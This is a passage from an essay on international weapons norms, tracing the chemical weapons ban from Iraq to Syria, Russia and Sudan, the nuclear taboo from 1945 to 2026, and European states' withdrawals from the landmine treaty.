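The exception in the table is the United States in 1945. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, raised the idea of using gas against Japanese troops holding out in caves and bunkers. Japan could have done little in return, and the United States hadn't ratified the Protocol. But President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 not to use gas first, and American officials worried about public opinion. This is the best wartime evidence for the norm, though the army's lack of preparation for gas warfare may have mattered as much. Jeffrey Legro attributes restraint in general to that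 kind of unpreparedness.

Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason neither side used gas against the other in Europe. But each side could also retaliate for the bombing of its cities, and this did not prevent the bombing for long. Deterrence works better when both sides recognise the same line and can tell when someone has crossed it. By 1939, for the reasons Price gives, there was such a line for gas but not for aerial bombing.

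### Iraq's impunity and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983, and UN investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons in 1984. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people. The Security Council did not blame Iraq by name until 1986 and never imposed sanctions for the attacks, because the major powers preferred Iraq to Iran. Iraq therefore had little punishment to fear, and gas helped it in battle. The Iraqi government denied the attacks for years, then admitted in July 1988 that it had used gas but said Iran had used it first.

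Negotiations on a stronger treaty had begun in 1980. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997. It bans making, storing and transferring chemical weapons, and using them even in retaliation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections. The Convention has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside.

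The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* points out that nuclear weapons had made gas redundant for the great powers, which may be partly why they gave it up. Destroying the stockpiles was still expensive and slow. Eight states declared stockpiles, and *The CWC at 25*, a history of the Convention, records that none of them met the original deadline of 2007. Libya, Russia and the United States then missed an extended deadline in 2012. Libya and Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last munition on 7 July 2023. The total came to 72,304 metric tons of chemical agent, more than half of it Russian.

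### Syria

Syria had not joined the Convention when rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria agreed to join and give up its stockpile. Other governments were outraged and wanted to punish Syria even though it had never signed the treaty, which Masterson takes as evidence that the norm reaches beyond the treaty. Syria's disarmament is poor evidence that it accepted the norm, because it disarmed under threat and did not disarm completely.

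An OPCW fact-finding mission looked into more than 100 reports of chemical attacks in Syria between 2013 and 2018, but it had no authority to say who was responsible. A joint UN and OPCW team had that authority, and it blamed the government for four attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for two. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in autumn 2017.

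In 2018 OPCW members voted to let the organisation itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks, over the objections of Russia and Syria. The team set up to do this found that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on Ltamenah in 2017, and later blamed it for a chlorine attack on Saraqib. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. *The CWC at 25* describes this work as a new norm of attribution and argues that predictions of the treaty regime's collapse tend to overlook it.

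The overthrow of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, rather than the attribution of chemical attacks to his government, opened Syria's remaining sites to inspectors. By January 2026 OPCW teams had visited 23 sites under the new government, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Assad had declared 26, and the inspectors suspected more than 100 others. That May they found dozens of undeclared munitions. Some were bombs of the type that Syrian aircraft had dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News's *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, and others were rockets like those that hit Ghouta. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

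Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff that he doubted a complete accounting would ever be possible (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). Israel has bombed several of the sites, and inspectors had to leave the country in March because of the war with Iran.

Syria's new rulers have good reason to mean what they say. The minister who led their delegation to the OPCW conference in November used to attend such meetings for the White Helmets, who rescued people from Assad's attacks. But Syria also wants to rebuild its ties with the West. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, a day after the United States said it would take the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether Syria would cooperate as fully without such rewards.

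### Russia and the inspectors

In March 2018, less than a year after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists developed. Dawn Sturgess, a British woman, died from the same poison that July. OPCW laboratories confirmed the agent but did not say who used it. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russian military intelligence officers carried out the attack and that President Putin authorised it, according to Serjeants’ Inn Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry* (2025).

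German, French, Swedish and OPCW-designated laboratories also found a Novichok in samples from the opposition leader Alexei Navalny after he collapsed in August 2020. He survived but died in prison in 2024. Two years later, five European governments said their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body (Government of Sweden, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*, 2026). Russia called this "absurd insinuations" and argued that the Convention does not cover epibatidine (Kyiv Post, *‘Absurd Insinuations’*). The legal argument is weak, because the Convention covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. With that argument, though, Russia disputed only the scope of the ban.

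Inspectors have confirmed far less chemical weapons use in the war in Ukraine than Ukraine alleges. In November 2024 the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had found CS, a type of tear gas, in a grenade and a soil sample from a Ukrainian trench. The Convention allows police to use CS but bans it as a method of warfare. The OPCW confirmed CS in further samples in February and June 2025, but did not say in any of the three reports who was responsible.

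Ukraine then led its own investigation, with OPCW help, into a drone attack in September 2024. The investigation's report, published on 17 November, was the first to connect the gas with the Russian military, according to *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026). The evidence included a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which the investigators say shows the drone dropping the grenade. Britain says OPCW staff have confirmed that the investigators' methods met OPCW standards.

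Ukraine's count of attacks with dangerous chemicals rose from over 4,600 in November 2024 to over 12,500 in March 2026 and over 14,000 by November 2026. (*Росія понад 125 тисячі разів застосовувала боєприпаси з хімічними речовинами* (LB.ua, 2026) misprints the March figure as 125,000 in its headline.) Outside inspectors have examined samples from only a few incidents, so Ukraine's totals have not been independently confirmed.

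Reports of chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, are more serious. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using it, but the OPCW considered the evidence insufficient at the time. Herman and Ruhaven-Engelsen report in *Russia's Use of Chemical Weapons* that in July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services called Russian use of chloropicrin and tear gas "standard practice". The OPCW has not confirmed this claim. Russia denies using chemical weapons and has accused Ukraine of using chloropicrin twice in 2026, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

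FDD (2026), an American think tank that campaigns for a harder line, complains that Russia has faced no meaningful penalty through the OPCW. This is nearly right. Russia lost its seat on the organisation's Executive Council in 2023, and Britain and the European Union have sanctioned Russian military units, but these penalties do not seem to have changed what happens at the front.

### The allegations against Sudan

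The United States concluded in April 2025 that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in 2024 in its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. The US has imposed two rounds of sanctions, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). In September 2026 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, using material from an unnamed Middle Eastern intelligence agency, described a secret programme to make chlorine bombs.

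allAfrica reports in *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) that former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi and found their accounts credible, but could not conclude that chemical weapons had caused what the witnesses described. Lennie Phillips, a former inspector who studied the newspapers' material, thought it was consistent with a weapons programme but not enough to establish that chemical weapons had been used. Filling gas canisters for use as bombs would break the Convention even if nobody dropped them.

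Sudan denies the accusations and has set up its own committee of inquiry. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said in November that no country had given her staff detailed information. SUNA's *Aucune preuve documentée à l'appui des accusations contre le pays* (2026), from Sudan's state news agency, presents her remark as a sign that the accusations lack proof. But she had called the lack of information disappointing and asked governments to share what they had, in confidence if necessary. The United States says its finding rests on rigorous technical analysis, but it has not passed on the details, which makes the accusation harder to judge. Sudan lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in the same week as Dallafior's remark.

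### Telling erosion from strain

Sudan, Syria under Assad and Russia all denied using chemical weapons, and Sudan reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to the Convention when it answered the charges. Russia has had little to fear from the OPCW, so it probably isn't denying their use only to escape punishment. It presumably still expects other countries, including some it wants as friends, to object to chemical weapons.

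But a government can deny every attack and still keep whatever advantage the gas gives it. Chlorine rarely kills, but the chemical weapons researcher Anneleen van der Meer explains in allAfrica's *Sudan's Military Is Accused of Using Chlorine Bombs* that it causes panic and exposes fleeing people to conventional attack. Ukraine says Russia uses tear gas for the same purpose, to drive soldiers out of their trenches. A rule weakens when someone breaks it repeatedly with little penalty, even if the violator denies it in public.

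Masterson judges the norm by how rarely anyone uses the weapons and how severely others respond. Both measures are useful, but a single ruthless government could make the norm look weak on either, so what violators and everyone else do next also matters. The norm is under strain if violators are few and hide what they do, while other governments investigate and impose some penalty. It is eroding if violators begin to defend gas openly, if armies issue it and train with it as ordinary equipment, if states that could easily do without it adopt it, or if other governments stop responding.

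By these standards, the ban on nerve agents in battle is under strain. The known users since 1997 are few, and no government defends using them. The ban on tear gas in battle is probably eroding within the Russian army, if the Dutch and German intelligence services are right that its use is routine. That was always the weakest part of the rule. The United States used CS in Vietnam and argued that the Geneva Protocol allowed it. The Convention's negotiators banned tear gas in war partly because they feared it would lead to deadlier chemicals, as it had in 1914 and 1915. Confirmed use of chloropicrin would therefore be a bad sign.

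The response to Russia is mixed. In 2021 the number of states that formally asked it to explain Navalny's poisoning rose from 45 to 55. In November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on it to stop using riot-control agents in Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. They also want the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, as it did in Syria. If the OPCW's members refuse, or agree but don't act on the findings, the case that the taboo is eroding will be much stronger.

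Ukraine's own conduct also tests the norm. Reservations to the Geneva Protocol allowed many states to retaliate in kind against a chemical attack, but the Convention forbids it. Russia accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons, but the OPCW has not confirmed any Ukrainian use. If Ukraine has refrained through years of chemical attacks, its restraint is some of the best recent evidence for the norm, though it may also reflect Ukraine's dependence on weapons from governments that would be appalled by chemical retaliation.

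## The taboo on nuclear weapons

Governments first promised not to use gas shells before any army had them, but the idea that nobody should use nuclear weapons took hold only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No victor imposed this restraint on the nuclear powers, and none of them has accepted a general treaty ban on using the bomb. So the rule never had an enforcer whose departure could test whether it would last, as the inspectors' departure from Germany in 1927 tested disarmament there.

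Fear of retaliation explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other once each could destroy the other. It explains less about wars between a nuclear power and an enemy without the bomb, so those wars are the best places to look for a taboo. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, studied American decisions in three of them: Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War.

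### From ordinary weapon to "peculiar monster"

Most American leaders in 1945 saw the atomic bomb as an ordinary weapon with unusual power. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed "as legitimate as any other" explosive weapon. About 86% of Americans approved of its use. But President Truman soon had doubts. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he halted atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he put the weapons in the custody of a civilian agency rather than the armed forces.

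Some of the scientists who built the bomb suggested in June 1945 that public opinion might make it as unusable as poison gas. When reports of radiation deaths arrived from Japan after the war, the War Department played them down. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, thinks officials were worried that the bomb would be compared to poison gas. In August 1948 a United Nations commission classed atomic weapons with lethal chemical and biological weapons as "weapons of mass destruction".

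When the Korean War began in 1950, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the American armed services, had military reasons not to use the atomic bomb. They had too few to spare from the defence of Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Diplomats worried about world opinion. That November, a State Department officer warned that the world would react quite differently to atomic bombs than to conventional ones, even if they achieved no more, because the A-bomb had become "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Later that month, President Truman let slip at a press conference that the bomb's use was under consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington.

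Truman also gave up at least one specific target, a dam on the Yalu River. The air force's chief of staff had dropped the largest American conventional bomb on the dam and barely scarred it. According to Dean Rusk, then a senior State Department official, the chief of staff reported that only nuclear weapons could destroy it, and Truman refused to use them. But American leaders, though reluctant to use the bomb, were still willing to plan for it. In April 1951 Washington authorised its commander in Korea to make an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

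The military objections may have depended partly on the moral ones. Tannenwald notes that officers who wanted to use the bomb found suitable targets in Korea, while those who opposed it found none. Almost no American troops had trained for nuclear warfare on a battlefield, which she attributes partly to Truman's unwillingness to treat the bomb as a normal weapon.

### Eisenhower's campaign against the taboo

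Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and wanted the military to judge atomic weapons by cost and effect, as it would any other weapon. On seven occasions that spring, his National Security Council discussed using them in Korea. On 31 March he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons would have to be destroyed". Dulles admitted at the same meeting that the United States could not use an A-bomb given world opinion at the time.

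This is excellent evidence that a constraint existed, because the two men were talking in private, with no enemy to impress, and both wanted to get rid of it. It is weaker evidence that the constraint would have held. In May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks failed. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions and make them better targets for the bombs. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald argues that the taboo prevented a casual decision and gained time, which seems right, but we can't know what Eisenhower would have done if the talks had collapsed.

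After the war his administration tried to change the norm itself. In October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". The next year NATO decided to meet a Soviet conventional attack with tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones intended for battlefields. Dulles argued in speeches and articles that these were not weapons of mass destruction.

The campaign failed, largely because the public was learning more about radiation. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 increased alarm about fallout, and protest movements spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan. The Soviet Union encouraged opposition for its own purposes. In 1950 some 500 million people had signed a communist-led peace council's petition against the bomb. By the mid-1950s most Americans told pollsters that their country shouldn't use nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower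 told Dulles in 1958 that perhaps two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed the administration's nuclear policy.

In the inequality from the first section, the taboo raised pS and D for these two men because they expected allies and voters to punish them. It hardly changed M, their own aversion to the act.

### Vietnam and the Gulf

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed North Vietnam's ports, bridges and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the actual war caused. He recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had very little to do with the decision not to use them. Officials were more worried that China would send its army, as it had in Korea, although the Joint Chiefs thought this less likely than the civilians did.

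Some of those civilians seem to have rejected the weapons outright. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said in a meeting in November 1964 that he "could not imagine a case where they would be considered". In September 1967 a White House aide listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last, which he marked "virtually unthinkable", was to create a nuclear wasteland in part of North Vietnam.

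Samuel Cohen was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military. In 1965 he described to State Department planners some hypothetical weapons that would use a small nuclear explosion to propel conventional projectiles. The planners opposed all of them, including one whose nuclear explosion would take place in the United States. They objected to any nuclear explosion in war, not just to the harm it might do to Vietnamese civilians or the fallout it might cause over Vietnam.

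When North Vietnamese forces besieged the American base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, General Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington quickly shut it down for fear of a leak, but rumours got out anyway and caused an outcry.

Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, had few such scruples. His aides planned a massive attack on North Vietnam, and a separate study looked at using nuclear weapons on its rail links with China. Nixon cancelled the attack after huge protests that October. Tannenwald counts this as a case of the taboo restraining him through other people's opinions. The case is weaker than her others because the nuclear study was secret and the protesters opposed the war as a whole.

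In 1991 the United States fought Iraq, which had chemical weapons but no nuclear ones. President Bush decided beforehand not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used gas, though his officials let Iraq believe he might. John Sununu, his chief of staff, reportedly said of nuclear use, "we just don't do things like that." When Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." But Powell's memoirs also describe a study he then ordered, which found it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to do serious damage to a single Iraqi division in the desert. Because the United States also had a large conventional advantage, it had little to gain by breaking the rule against nuclear use.

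Most of this evidence comes from one country. Tannenwald adds in a later article that the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons in Afghanistan, even to avoid defeat, though she admits that it is hard to be sure what Soviet leaders believed. She also notes that Israeli leaders were reluctant to consider using them in 1967 and 1973, partly for moral reasons, according to the historian Avner Cohen. India promised in 1999 not to use nuclear weapons first, but Pakistan, whose conventional forces are weaker, refused to make the same promise.

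### Deterrence, tradition or taboo

Realists can explain much of this record without a taboo. North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful backers, and the United States had other ways to fight. A government might also hold back for fear of setting a precedent, since the next user could be an enemy. Tannenwald finds little sign of that fear in the 1950s, but it was probably more important later, once more states had the bomb or could build it. Most damagingly for her argument, none of these wars threatened America's survival. General Ridgway, who commanded in Korea, called nuclear use "the ultimate in immorality", but made an exception for retaliation and the survival of the homeland. Throughout the Cold War, NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a war in Europe. The taboo has therefore never been tested when B, the gain from breaking it, was very large.

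Tannenwald argues that deterrence and military convenience can't explain why some officials complained privately that moral opinion was stopping them from using nuclear weapons, or why others refused to discuss using them. She does not claim that the taboo alone explains why the weapons weren't used.

The political scientist T. V. Paul accepts that deterrence doesn't fully explain why states have refrained from using nuclear weapons, but he calls the other influence a tradition of non-use rather than a taboo. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025) describes this tradition, a view Scott Sagan shares, as a habit of treating nuclear weapons differently and an understanding that breaking the habit would have serious effects. A tradition of this kind is weaker than a taboo because it rests on leaders' judgment of what is prudent, which can change.

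Whether the rule is called a tradition or a taboo matters most if somebody breaks it. One violation could easily end a tradition, but a taboo can survive if everyone else is appalled. Tannenwald points out that the abuse scandals in the Catholic Church did not weaken the taboo on paedophilia. But the abusers hid what they did, whereas a government that used a nuclear weapon could not hide it and would probably defend it as necessary. Chemical weapons are a more relevant comparison, and the norm against them survived heavy use by Iraq and later use by Syria.

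"Tradition" also fits 1953 poorly, because the supposed tradition was less than eight years old and Eisenhower was already complaining about a taboo. Public revulsion constrained him. "Taboo" seems the right word for McNamara's view and for the reaction Cohen met at the State Department. Paul's more prudential account better fits Nixon, and probably most governments that plan for nuclear war while hoping to avoid it.

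### Precise weapons

Goddard and Larkin think this debate lumps together reasons for restraint that should be separated. In the Cold War these reasons mostly led to the same conclusion, because any large nuclear weapon would kill enormous numbers of civilians, but they lead to different conclusions about small, accurate weapons.

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Likely effect of precise weapons |
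|---|---|
| Cost: nuclear war would be unbearably destructive | Use becomes more likely |
| Credibility: the enemy believes the threat to retaliate | Use becomes less likely |
| Taboo: every nuclear weapon is unacceptable | Little change |
| Civilian immunity: nuclear weapons kill too many bystanders | Use becomes more likely |
| Contestation: people dispute which norm applies | Either, depending on who wins |

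Nuclear weapons vary widely in power and accuracy. A warhead on America's Minuteman III missile explodes with the force of about 300,000 tons of TNT and typically lands within 120 to 200 metres of its target. The newer B61-12 bomb can be set as low as 300 tons and may land within five metres. By one estimate that Goddard and Larkin cite, a strike on China's missile silos with Minuteman warheads would kill three to four million people, while precise weapons might reduce that to as few as 700. The lower figure assumes that the weapons explode in the air, which causes less fallout, and that the war ends with that strike.

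Goddard and Larkin see a risk for the campaign behind the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The campaign condemns nuclear weapons because they kill civilians indiscriminately, so it may have no answer when supporters of more precise nuclear weapons say that theirs do not. In the interview *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (Larkin and Goddard, 2025), Goddard says nobody knows how this dispute will end.

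That means contestation predicts very little, though past disputes offer some guidance. In 1977 and 1978 the United States considered building the neutron bomb, which produces less blast and more radiation than other nuclear weapons, and public outcry helped persuade President Carter to shelve it. One objection was that it made nuclear weapons seem more usable. So the line between nuclear and conventional weapons has withstood this argument before, as it did against Dulles. But both decisions came after years of protest, and no comparable mass movement exists now.

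### Permissive publics and cautious officials

Survey evidence suggests that the taboo is weaker among ordinary Americans than Tannenwald finds it among some officials. For *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked about 750 Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a remote site, and to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike that would kill about the same number of civilians. When each strike had a 90% chance of success, roughly 19% preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, just over half did. They conclude that the American public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use and decides mainly by military usefulness.

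Sagan and Valentino's 2017 experiment gave about 780 Americans a choice like Truman's in 1945. They read that a war with Iran had reached a stalemate and that an invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. The alternative was a nuclear attack on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. About 56% preferred the nuclear attack when it would kill 100,000 civilians. When it would kill two million, 48% still preferred it, and nearly 60% said they would approve if the president ordered it.

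Americans are not unusually willing to use nuclear weapons. In a 2022 study, Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino gave people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel a mock news story about terrorists in Libya preparing a chemical attack on their capital. A nuclear strike had a 90% chance of stopping the attack and a conventional strike 45%, and either strike would cause 2,700 deaths. The French were about as willing as the Americans to use nuclear weapons, and the Israelis were more willing.

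Ordinary polls give different results from the experiments. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, report that 81% of 802 Italians considered nuclear weapons fundamentally different and their use always wrong. Only 10% thought their use could be appropriate. They suggest that such polls measure detached opinions, while the experiments measure emotional attitudes. That may be partly right, but the experiments also give people a strong reason to choose the bomb. The mock story's headline said that military leaders thought a nuclear strike would double the chance of success.

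Other researchers have changed the scenarios and got different results. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated one of the experiments with questions about ethics and the laws of war, and found that norms against targeting civilians did reduce support. In a Russian survey by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco, respondents did not support even a demonstration explosion in an empty area. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) argue that fictitious scenarios lack real political stakes, so they built an experiment around Donald Trump's remarks on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election.

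Officials in wargames have been more cautious. Reid Pauly examined the records of 26 political-military games that American policymakers played during the Cold War and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies who had none. Goddard and Larkin, summarizing his work, stress that the players feared retaliation and looking like warmongers.

The contrast is partly due to method. A survey respondent is told the odds and the number of deaths, makes one choice, and faces nothing afterwards. A player in a game has to propose the strike to colleagues, then deal with the enemy's next move and with angry allies. Surveys also present the nuclear option to everyone, so they can't show whether respondents would have thought of it unprompted, and a large part of a taboo is that the option doesn't occur to people. The games also took place decades before the surveys,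 so the gap could reflect the period as well as the people.

Neither method shows how far anyone has internalized the rule. The experiments are good evidence that many people set aside their aversion when the bomb offers a clear advantage, but they don't show how the same people would react to photographs of a burned city. The games show how officials reasoned when they had to consider consequences, but a player who refuses to use the bomb to protect America's reputation may have no moral objection to using it.

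Leaders have held back from using nuclear weapons partly because they expected condemnation, but the surveys suggest they may be wrong to expect it. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC 68, an American policy paper of 1950, which predicted that more people abroad than at home would doubt the justice of a nuclear war. But in survey experiments in the United States and India that Lawfare describes, people were no less supportive of a nuclear attack by an allied or partner country than of one by their own. Support ranged from 37% to 54%, although none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons. A leader who believed these figures would have less reason than Eisenhower had to fear public opinion.

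### Use, testing and acquisition in 2026

Some nuclear norms are in worse condition than others. Several bad developments since 2022 have led people to speak of a general collapse, but those developments concern different norms.

| Rule | Legal basis | Recent strain |
|---|---|---|
| No use in war | No general ban that binds the nuclear powers | Russian threats over Ukraine |
| No test explosions | Treaty of 1996, not in force | Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023; American announcement in 2025 |
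| No new nuclear-armed states | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Debates among America's allies |
| Limits on the largest arsenals | New START | Expired in February 2026 |
| No nuclear weapons in orbit | Outer Space Treaty of 1967 | American allegations against Russia |

Vladimir Putin has repeatedly hinted at nuclear use to discourage Western help for Ukraine, and in November 2024 he approved a doctrine that widened the conditions for it. These threats damage the norm because they present nuclear use as a normal tool of policy. But Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in the autumn of 2022, when its army was retreating and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons of its own. In November 2022, Russia also accepted a declaration by the G20 group of large economies that called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Its restraint may reflect fear of NATO's response, pressure from China and India,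 or doubts about how much a battlefield weapon would achieve. Without Russian records, we cannot know how much the taboo contributed.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its expiry left the two largest arsenals without treaty limits and could lead to a costly build-up. The expiry is weak evidence that either country is more willing to use its weapons, since the norm against using them developed in the 1950s and 1960s, while both arsenals were growing fast.

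A treaty backs the norm against nuclear testing, but it cannot take effect without several states that have refused to ratify it, including the United States and China. *Nuclear norms under pressure* (Vieluf, 2025) counts 187 signatures and 177 ratifications, and notes that only North Korea has tested since the 1990s. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

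Vieluf argues that the nuclear norms reinforce one another, so a test would also weaken the rule against use. American officials once had a similar fear that using nuclear explosions for excavation and other industrial purposes would get the world used to them. But the tests of the 1950s helped create the taboo on use, because fallout frightened people who had paid little attention to the bomb. An underground test now would be less visible and might neither weaken the taboo nor strengthen it.

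Acquiring nuclear weapons is also a separate matter from using them, as the German and Japanese debates show. A country can want its own bomb purely to deter an attack, with no intention of striking first. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty held their latest review in New York in the spring of 2026. The previous two, in 2015 and 2022, ended without an agreed final document, the first because of a dispute over a proposed weapons-free zone in the Middle East and the second because of a dispute over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. These failures show how poor relations between governments are, but neither dispute was about whether any country may use nuclear weapons.

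Russia's reported orbital nuclear weapon could test the rule against use more directly. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear device able to destroy other satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a UN resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. An explosion in space might kill nobody immediately, so objections based on civilian deaths would be weaker than they are for an attack on a city. If the weapon were used, other governments' reactions would show whether they object to every use of a nuclear weapon, as Cohen's audience did in 1965, or mainly to the mass killing that has always come with it.

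## Landmines and torture, two rules that states accepted and then set aside

The bans on anti-personnel landmines and torture are better cases than the nuclear taboo for studying what happens when a government accepts a rule and later stops keeping it, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Five European countries left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026, after announcing their decision and following the treaty's procedure for leaving. The United States broke the ban on torture after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but kept its policy secret and went on saying that it did not torture.

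### How the mine ban came about

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close, sometimes decades after a war ends. In the early 1990s most armies considered it an ordinary weapon. Arms control talks at the United Nations worked by consensus, so any major military power could block a ban.

Charities and human rights organisations formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 and presented mines as a humanitarian problem rather than a military one. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to return to Ottawa in 1997 to sign a complete ban, with or without the great powers. Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa and other medium-sized states then negotiated the treaty outside the UN and refused the United States an exception for Korea.

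The Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, forbids members to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must also destroy their stocks and clear mined land. The treaty sets no penalties, but most members have done much of what it requires. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), they have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 157 of the 162 members report having none left. Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa* gives an estimate of roughly 25,000 people killed or injured each year around 1999 by mines and other leftover explosives. In 2025 the number was at least 6,929. The treaty doesn't explain the whole fall, since several wars also ended. The 2025 figure was also the highest since 2020.

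Some countries that never joined changed their behaviour too. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the United States stopped making new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country for clearance. It transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. This looks like a norm influencing a non-member, but the United States also had other weapons that could do most of what mines do. In December 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ended the limits on where American forces could use them. According to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026), the latest annual report by the campaign's researchers lists the United States as a possible user. Russia and Myanmar, which also stayed out of the treaty, have used mines extensively.

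### Five exits and a claimed suspension

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. They wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice to potentially use new weapons systems", according to JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025). Two weeks later Finland announced that it also intended to leave.

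| Country | Joined | Parliament approved exit | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | 16 April 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 8 May 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 4 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | June 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | June 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania's parliament voted 107 to 0 to leave the landmine ban treaty, with three abstentions (Meduza, *Lithuanian parliament votes to withdraw from landmine ban treaty*, 2025). Latvia's parliament voted 66 to 14 to leave, with two abstentions (Perepechko, *The Latvian Parliament supported the countryʼs withdrawal from the Convention*).

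All five governments gave the threat from Russia as their main reason for leaving. Estonia argued that limiting its own weapons would put it at a disadvantage, because Russia had never joined the treaty and was using mines widely in Ukraine (Babel's *Estonia voted to withdraw from the Convention*). In Latvia, the head of the parliamentary foreign affairs committee wanted the army to have "room for manoeuvre" if an attack threatened (Saeima's *Latvia to withdraw from Ottawa Convention* (2025)). The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence stressed that leaving would signal that the region would use every means to defend itself. Finland's armed forces have said that if they need mines, they will map them and plan their removal.

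Poland relied most on the experience of the war. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of parliament's defence committee, said that Ukraine had laid almost three million anti-personnel mines along the border at the start of the invasion and had badly delayed the Russians (UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*). If that is true, Ukraine committed an enormous breach of the treaty in 2022 that other members hardly noticed, so the figure is somewhat doubtful. Her other argument, which doesn't depend on the figure, was that there would be mines on Polish soil in any war, and the only question was whether some of them would be Polish.

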